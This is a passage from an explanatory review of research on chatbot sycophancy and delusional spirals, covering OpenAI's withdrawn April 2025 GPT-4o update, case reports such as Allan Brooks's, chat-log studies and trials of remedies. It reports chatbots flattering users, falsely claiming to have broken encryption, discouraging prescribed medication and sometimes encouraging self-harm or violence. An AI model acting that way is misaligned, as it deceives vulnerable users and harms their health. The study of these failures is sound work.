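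Gradual shifts like this should not produce a sudden turn on the day of a switch, so the second prediction is more informative. But a new version might change what people ask because it is better at some tasks or refuses others, which would produce a turn without any loop through training data. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they don't know why diversity dropped.

### Why records rarely show that a belief changed

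Most conversations are too short to show what the user believed both before and after the reply. Conversations in WildChat average about 2.5 exchanges, and 59% have only one. In those, the user writes nothing after the chatbot's answer, so the record doesn't show whether it convinced her, annoyed her or had no effect.

Following the same person across conversations would help, but WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, which several people can share and one person can change. Anthropic's researchers examined each conversation on its own. Safety systems that monitor live conversations may also miss gradual changes. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) note in *Technological folie à deux* that content filters are designed to catch overtly harmful replies and are relatively insensitive to beliefs that strengthen gradually.

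Some users say a chatbot has changed their mind. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. The signs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" and actions such as ending a relationship. Most of these users expressed no regret. The researchers think the figure is probably a minimum, because people can act on a false belief without telling the chatbot. But it could overstate how often chatbots change minds, because someone who thanks a chatbot for opening her eyes may already have been almost certain.

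Even a clear change during a conversation may have a cause other than the chatbot. Zu compared American users' messages from just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. Their political conversations became more opinionated, more emotional and more extreme, while those in other countries did not. Someone who looked only at the American chats might have attributed the change to the chatbot instead of the news.

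Changes in a whole population can mislead in a similar way. Bing Copilot's users as a group took on more complex tasks over six months of 2024, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that individuals hardly changed their habits. Most of the shift came from new users who differed from earlier ones. If the opinions in a company's records became more extreme over a year, researchers would have to rule out a similar change in who was using the chatbot before concluding that it had changed people's minds.

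Random assignment could separate these causes. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users but not others. Researchers could survey both groups at the start and again months later, while people kept asking whatever they liked. AI companies could run the same test without an extension, because they control the replies.

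## Case reports and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike most records of ordinary use, case reports follow one person for days or weeks. The best draw on the full chat, so a reader can see whether a claim came from the user or the chatbot. Many published cases involve GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024. In April 2025, an update made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

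### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during the last stage of training, several reward signals score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The update also included more recent data and changes to memory.

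Adding a reward signal can change which answer scores highest. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply gets 8 out of 10 from the main signal and 4 from user feedback, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. The honest reply scores higher on the main signal alone, but if the two signals count equally, the flattering reply comes out ahead by 15 to 12.

| Weight of user feedback | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
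|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's statements don't give the real weights.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, and the company released the update.

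The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about a day.

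In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer explanation on 2 May, it added that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

This fits Shapira and colleagues' argument that training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test of each change on its own. It also did not report how much more often the model agreed with people, or whether anyone's beliefs changed that weekend. The withdrawn update cannot explain the best-documented case of a false belief, because that case began on 6 May, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version.

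### Three hundred hours on a formula

DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* republishes a New York Times investigation from August 2025. Times reporters obtained the full ChatGPT history of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from outside Toronto with no history of mental illness. Brooks spent about 300 hours over 21 days talking with the chatbot. He wrote 90,000 words, and it produced more than a million.

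Brooks began by asking for a simple explanation of pi. The chat moved on to physics, and he remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, considers this the turning point, because the earlier replies had been fairly straightforward and accurate.

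Brooks then offered a vague idea about numbers and time, which ChatGPT called "revolutionary". He had not finished high school and was sceptical, so eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed famous people without formal degrees.

From then on, the chatbot built on the idea as well as praising it. It named the theory "Chronoarithmics" and suggested uses in fields such as logistics and cryptography. When Brooks wanted proof, it wrote real computer programs, and when these made little progress, it falsely reported that it had broken industry-standard encryption. That would have put the world's payments at risk, so it told him to warn the authorities and drafted the messages. Only one person replied. ChatGPT said the experts' silence showed how serious the findings were, and that surveillance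 by a security agency was "now probable".

Brooks made the original remark, but ChatGPT supplied the name, the uses and the invented test results, so it amplified his idea and did not just reflect it. Brooks also asked for a reality check more than 50 times. He treated each answer as a second opinion, although it came from the same conversation he was trying to check.

Brooks stopped believing in the work after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Gemini was not necessarily more sceptical than ChatGPT, because when the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of his conversation, both responded much as ChatGPT had. The earlier messages therefore seem to have strongly influenced the responses, as they did in Mehta and colleagues' statistical model.

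According to Futurism, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the chat using automated classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT. They labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. Running the same classifiers on long chats about ordinary subjects, such as gardening, would help show whether these rates are unusual.

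Clinicians disagree about Brooks's state of mind. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disputes that cannabis played a part. A therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Psychiatrists usually define a delusion as a belief that doesn't change despite contrary evidence, but Brooks kept looking for an outside opinion and changed his mind when he got one.

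### Two patients whose doctors read the chats

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He came to an emergency department in England after about a week of severe insomnia and racing thoughts that followed heavy drug use at a recreational event. He had been using GPT-4o to make sense of the drug experience, and later gave his doctors a transcript.

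As in Brooks's case, the user's questions became grander and the replies built on them. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT told him that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it agreed only in the sense that his perception had shifted, but suggested that he might be at "the frontier of human consciousness". When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT treated his doubt as a sign that he was well, answering that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care.

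The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. He declined it and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him. He refused the antipsychotic again some weeks later, after his care plan restricted his use of chatbots, so the advice may not have been decisive. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs he had taken the more likely cause of his illness, and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. He recovered, and wrote that psychosis had made him vulnerable and that technology had "amplified that vulnerability".

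*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports the case of Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional in the United States. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a stimulant, but had never had psychosis. She had a firm understanding of how language models work. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

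ChatGPT first warned that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She gave it more details and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". It then listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her that she was not crazy but "at the edge of something". Several hours later a psychiatric hospital admitted her. Her delusions resolved fully with treatment, and she went home after seven days.

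The delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic drug, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep again while travelling. She was still using ChatGPT heavily, but it now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and this time the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. The relapse suggests that she could become ill without a flattering chatbot, but the chatbot may still have contributed the first time. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the transcript that it helped to form the original belief.

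### Messages from 19 people

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. They read samples of the chats, developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, and had a Gemini model apply the codes to every message. The model's labels matched those of the majority of human annotators in 77.9% of a test sample. Mehta and colleagues used the same kind of records for their model of mutual influence.

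| What the message contained | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it has feelings or consciousness | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarises what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |

Moore and colleagues report some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages (more than 80% in one passage of the paper). However, their definition includes summarising the user's statements to show understanding, which good listeners also do. Their figure for grand significance is better evidence of unwarranted praise.

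After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long, on average, after either side expressed such interest. That may be because affection keeps people talking, or because people who are already attached both express affection and talk longer.

The consequences could be grave, and one of the 19 people died by suicide. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in 33.3% of cases. (The paper also gives this figure as 17%, which is close to its separate figure for how often the chatbot discouraged violence.)

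The sample can't show how these conversations differ from harmless ones. Many participants came from a support group. Moore and colleagues excluded chats without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Where they could identify the model, most messages came from GPT-4o. But *DelusionEval* (2026) replayed conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals and found that current chatbots still produced the same kinds of replies.

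### Two accounts of how the belief grows

Dohnány and colleagues explain such cases as a feedback loop. A user states a suspicion and the chatbot validates it. She then states it more firmly, and this becomes part of the context for the next reply. If she also withdraws from friends, she loses the people most likely to object. The loop should be strongest in people who form confident beliefs on little evidence, as some people with psychosis do. The formal models of spiralling describe a similar process, but assume a user who reasons perfectly.

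To test the idea, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o mini play a worker with some degree of paranoia and another play a chatbot. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the model adapts to a paranoid partner, but no people took part, and the researchers had told some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, doubts that a false belief always starts with either the user or the chatbot and passes to the other. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026), she starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook does part of his remembering with the notebook. A chatbot can be a tool of this kind, but it also answers like a companion, so it can make users feel that somebody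 else shares their reality.

Osler's main example is a man arrested at Windsor Castle in 2021 with a loaded crossbow. Doctors judged that he had psychosis. He had told his companion on the chatbot app Replika that he was an assassin who planned to kill the Queen, and the companion called the plan "very wise". Many people with delusions never act on them, and Osler speculates that the companion's apparent agreement made this man's belief feel shared and therefore easier to act on.

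The two accounts agree about most of what happens in a long chat, but they differ on how much a less flattering chatbot would help. In the feedback-loop account, sycophancy causes much of the reinforcement, so reducing it should weaken the loop. Osler points out that a chatbot also has to take the user's word for most of what she says about her life. If she asks how to recover an inheritance that her mother is hiding in Switzerland, even a chatbot that never flatters may offer practical advice, because it can't check whether the inheritance exists. Brooks's formula was a public claim that an outsider could assess from a single description, but a suspicion about a colleague would be much harder to correct this way.

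### Whether the belief came first

Sceptics accept the transcripts but question whether the chatbot caused the delusions. Another Times investigation described Eugene Torres, a New York accountant who had asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation. Longreads (2025) quotes ChatGPT as telling him, "You're waking up." According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*, ChatGPT also suggested that he abandon friends and family. Gruber (2025), a technology writer, objected that the story gave plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. This is a fair criticism of the claim that ChatGPT caused the delusions, but feeding a delusion can also do serious harm.

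Sometimes the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Doctors had diagnosed psychosis and begun treatment before he started spending most evenings with a chatbot. Heavy use can therefore be a result of illness, since people who can't sleep or have withdrawn from others have more reason to talk to a machine. Delusions have also long featured new technology, so a delusion about ChatGPT might have been about television in an earlier decade. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them.

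"No history of mental illness" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because news stories seldom include a careful clinical assessment. Pierre and colleagues list lost sleep, recent trauma, drugs and undiagnosed mood disorders among the factors reporters could miss. Ms. A had several of these at once. Her first recovery followed hospital care, medication and a pause in the stimulant, so it is unclear which of these helped.

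The cases that reach the public are the more dramatic ones, and they are not independent of one another. Michigan Public (2026) reports on a man named James, who believed he had to rescue his chatbot. He recognised his own experience in a newspaper article about Brooks, then joined the support group that Brooks had helped to found. News coverage can help people like James, but it also brings similar cases to researchers' attention and gives people a shared story for describing what happened to them.

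Brooks's case, which has a full transcript, still shows that a chat can lead from an ordinary question, through praise and invented proof, to a belief that disrupts the user's life. It can't show how many other users have had the same experience, or whether Brooks would have developed some other grand idea that month without ChatGPT.

### How common such cases are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Shah and Morrin convert to about 560,000 people. The estimate comes from automated analysis of messages and counts people who seem unwell for any reason. If the same share of similar people who never use chatbots showed such signs in a given week, the estimate would not be evidence of harm. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on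 them.

Some evidence comes from hospital records rather than from the companies. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes in which Olsen and colleagues identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (about 1 in 7,700) whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use, and classified the chatbot's role in each case.

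| Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Set off symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Developed a harmful story with the patient over many exchanges | 0 |
| None of these | 1 |

In most of these cases, chatbots seem to have amplified an illness that had already begun. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, but 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. The zero in the table is weak evidence against Osler's account, because the researchers read doctors' notes and not the chats, where a jointly developed story would be visible.

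The OpenAI and Vanderbilt estimates measure different things, although Bergson and colleagues write that their Vanderbilt estimate converges with OpenAI's. OpenAI estimated the share of users who show signs of illness in a given week, whatever the cause. Bergson and colleagues estimated the share of mental health patients, over more than three years, whose notes link a chatbot to worse psychosis. Doctors who didn't ask about chatbots would have missed cases, and the estimate excludes people who never sought care at Vanderbilt. Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after GPT-4o's release, but chatbots were also becoming more popular.

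Morrin and coauthors (2026) call for a system that lets patients donate their chat transcripts and link them to their health records, and for studies that measure changes in certainty, sleep and openness to contrary evidence after a chat. If people who stayed well also donated transcripts, researchers could compare the two groups and check whether the chatbot's flattery began before or after the first symptoms.

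## Trials of ways to reduce reinforcement

Case reports can't show whether someone would have become just as certain without the chatbot's flattery. Trials of remedies provide better evidence, because if removing a factor leaves people less convinced of something false, that factor probably contributed. The inference is weaker when a remedy adds something, since aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Most trials also measure only the model's answers, and users won't necessarily become less certain when a chatbot agrees with them less often.

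### Instructions to the model

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence or two to the system prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives two examples. One is an instruction to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing. The other is firmer and includes the line "Treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree".

Such instructions can work well on factual questions. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) used 437 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Claude Sonnet 4 gave sycophantic answers to 9.6% of them, and a system prompt telling it to be truthful reduced this to 2.1%. A more elaborate system, which adjusts the model's behaviour during the conversation, reduced it to 1.4%. The two methods differed by about three answers, which could be chance. With a Gemini model, the elaborate system cut the rate from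 46.0% to 14.2%, still higher than Claude's original 9.6%.

Instructions may also help in more dangerous conversations. In simulations at Georgia Tech, reported in October 2026, a single instruction led to 73.8% fewer replies that affirmed delusions. But a simulation can't show whether a real person's delusion would have weakened.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic can also make its answers less certain. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models with questions in which the user stated a wrong belief. An instruction against sycophancy reduced switches from a correct answer to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without step-by-step reasoning, the instruction also led them to change about a fifth of their correct answers to uncertain ones.

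Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less able to promote conspiracy theories in experiments by Costello and colleagues. But in a trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, removing validating language did not leave users significantly less certain of their beliefs. These results fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts affect beliefs more than validation does.

### Changes to training

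Developers can also train a model to resist agreeing with users. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that Google's PaLM models repeated users' opinions less often after training on artificial examples. The method worked best when the researchers removed examples containing claims that the model could not judge, presumably because a model that doesn't know whether a claim is true can't learn from the example to put truth before the user's opinion.

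Other researchers changed the reward. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* looked for signs of sycophancy inside the reward model and lowered the reward for them. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward into five parts, including one for resisting pressure and another for factual correctness. Across five models, this reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points when the user suggested an answer in advance, a kind of pressure the training had not included.

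How large should a penalty be? In the earlier example based on the work of Shapira and colleagues, raters chose agreement in 55% of comparisons, and hard training (β = 10) raised the chance that the model endorsed a false belief from 20% to 65%. If developers subtract a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer, the result is

new odds of agreement = old odds × e^(β(Δr − λ))

Here Δr is the advantage that raters give to agreement, ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

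| Penalty, λ | Chance that the model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 8% |

Shapira and colleagues prove which correction stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In this example, it is a penalty of about 0.20. The proof assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, which no company has.

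Such a correction also leaves the original 20% in place. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests that this remainder can be large. It measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models, and found that much of it was present before the models were trained on preferences. Some came from pre-training and some from the next stage, in which models imitate example dialogues. Training on preferences then often made little or no difference. If that holds for commercial chatbots, developers will have to choose their example dialogues more carefully as well as fix the ratings. The finding is consistent with OpenAI's account of April 2025, because that update added a new reward based on users' ratings.

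All these results concern models' answers. The closest evidence about users' beliefs is Ms. A's relapse while using the less flattering GPT-5, but she had other risk factors, so we can learn little from her case about how such a model affects other people.

### Overcorrection

A model that never gives way will reject a user's correction even when the user is right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured two kinds of changed answer. In the first, which should be rare, the model drops a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one and asks whether it is sure. In the second, which should be common, the model corrects a wrong answer after seeing a reference note with real evidence.

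The researchers trained four small open models to resist pressure, accept evidence, or do both. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking test, as changes in percentage points.

| What the training rewarded | Gave in to pressure | Accepted a reference note | Accepted the same note as the user's own claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Accepting evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
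| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training against pressure made this model less likely to change its answers in general. It also lowered the accuracy of the model's first answers by 7.1 points on one test, though accuracy rose by 7.8 points on another. Across the four models, the training reduced yielding to pressure in 12 of 16 combinations of model and test. In 9 of those 12, the model became worse at accepting at least one form of evidence, sometimes only slightly.

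Rewarding both behaviours worked much better here, but in 7 of the 16 combinations it still failed to improve both. One reason may be that many of the same internal components drive the two behaviours, so weakening one tends to weaken the other. Larger models might separate them more easily.

Tests that count only inappropriate agreement, such as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, would miss this damage. Overcorrected models can also withhold support that a user deserves, as in Claude Sonnet 5's "wet blanket" replies. Li and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding warranted disagreement and leaving supportive behaviour unchanged.

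### Hiding the user's side, or her history

If a chatbot favours a user's view because the prompt reveals it, hiding the view should remove the bias. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes straight after dinner or leave them to soak. Each dispute appeared in four versions, with the user on either side and either side presented first, making 240 prompts.

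The researchers let the model send the dispute to a copy of itself without revealing which side was the user's. With this option, its decisions matched those of a model that had never known the user's side. This is good evidence that knowing the user's side caused the lean, because the dispute stayed the same. The method suits a dispute with two clear sides, but it would be harder to apply to a long conversation in which the user's opinion affects every sentence.

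Limiting memory applies the same idea less selectively. Jain and colleagues and the Meta researchers both found that adding a profile of the user made most models agree more, so leaving it out should avoid that increase. In the Meta study, the increase was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting profiles when a task calls for factual correction.

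Deleting the profile may not be enough, however. Past conversations raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points even without a profile, including when they came from a different invented person. Personal talk in general, not only facts about the user, seems to make models more agreeable. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Models make assumptions about the user that correlate with social sycophancy, and the researchers could reduce it by intervening on those assumptions.

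Information about a user can also help a chatbot protect them. *AI Psychosis* (2026) used GPT-5 to imitate real users in conversations with a chatbot. In one condition, the chatbot received a score for how delusional the user's latest message was, which substantially reduced the escalation of delusional language. A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations could not detect that a user had become steadily more paranoid over a month. But the users in this study were simulated, and none of these studies measured whether limiting a chatbot's memory changes a real person's beliefs.

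### The case for adapting to the user

Ranaldi and Pucci (2026) point out in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy* that much of a language model's usefulness comes from adapting to people's styles and preferences. A devout user who asks how to plan a funeral wants advice that fits her religion. If the tenant cares more about staying near her children's school than about saving money, advice that ignores this is worse.

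Another argument against removing personalisation is that a chatbot that knows nothing about its user still has default leanings. In Santurkar and colleagues' tests, these leanings were a poor match for the views of groups such as Mormons and people over 65. Without personalisation, these users would get answers that reflect other people's values rather than neutral answers.

The main argument against adapting is that users can't easily see it, as with perspective sycophancy. A common compromise is to let a user's values affect the recommendation but not the facts. The tenant and her landlord could get different advice on rent caps, but they should get the same estimate of how caps affect house-building.

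This rule is sound but incomplete, because a chatbot also decides which facts to mention. Chandra and colleagues showed in simulation that a selection of true facts can lead to false certainty. A stricter test would be whether the reply leaves out anything that would matter to the user by her own standards. The tenant may care about her children's chances of finding a flat in ten years, so a reply that respected her values would mention that fewer homes might be built, even though this counts against her current view.

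### Neutral questions, broader searches and warnings

Users can remove their opinion from the prompt themselves. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into ten statements of varying certainty. They sent all 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two model judges scored each reply from 0 to 15 for five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and avoiding disagreement.

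Replies to questions scored close to zero. Replies to statements scored higher, and higher still when the user wrote "I believe" or "I am convinced". The researchers then tested ways to reduce the scores for statements. The table shows their estimates converted to odds.

| Remedy | Reduction in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | Divided by 1.9 |
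| Having the model rephrase the statement as a question, then answer it | Divided by 2.6 |
| Having a separate model rephrase it first | Divided by 5.4 |

The separate model probably worked best because the answering model never saw the user's original statement. If so, this supports the self-blinding result.

Some of the effect may come from the scoring. A neutral question contains no opinion, so a judge has little to count as excessive agreement, even if the answer leans the same way as before. Scores were also low, with a median of 1 out of 15. Adas and colleagues, who measured verdicts instead of tone, found that stated opinions made little difference. Rephrasing may therefore remove more flattery than bias. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rephrasing could change what a user meant, particularly on sensitive subjects such as mental health.

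Pressing a chatbot until it agrees is a poor way to check a belief. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, graded 103,939 replies from eight models to users who pushed back over four turns. Models gave way on well-established facts in only 1.3% of cases, but on logic puzzles they gave way more often when the wrong answer took more clues to refute. They endorsed personal choices in 77% of conversations. The kind of question mattered far more than the user's tactics, and emotional appeals worked no better than plain repetition. An agreeing answer is therefore worth least where a claim is hard to check. (Endorsing a personal choice isn't always a fault, since many such choices are the user's to make.)

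Evidence about people's beliefs comes mostly from research on searching. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with search engines and chatbots. People tended to choose search terms that matched what they already believed, and the narrow results limited how much they changed their minds. Prompting people to correct for this themselves had little effect, but changing the search engine or chatbot to give broader answers led them to revise their beliefs more. This shows that narrow answers were part of what kept people from changing their minds, and that a remedy is more reliable when it doesn't depend on the user's effort.

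Warnings also depend on the user's effort. They protected most of Chandra and colleagues' simulated users, who applied them perfectly in every round. But neither the warnings in the autocomplete experiments nor labels on AI-written advice made real people harder to sway.

### Why companies may not adopt the remedies

Developers who succeed in reducing reinforcement can still lose customers, because people often prefer the version that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers need to directly address this incentive to keep chatbots agreeable. The incentive can be overcome, since users' complaints helped to end GPT-4o's April 2025 update within days.

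Even so, a small change in raters' preferences can undo a correction. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 kept the model's agreement with a false belief at 20% when raters chose agreement in 55% of comparisons. If they chose it in 60%, the same penalty would let agreement rise to 66%. A company that keeps training on users' ratings would have to keep measuring sycophancy and adjusting the penalty, and each adjustment could lower its ratings.
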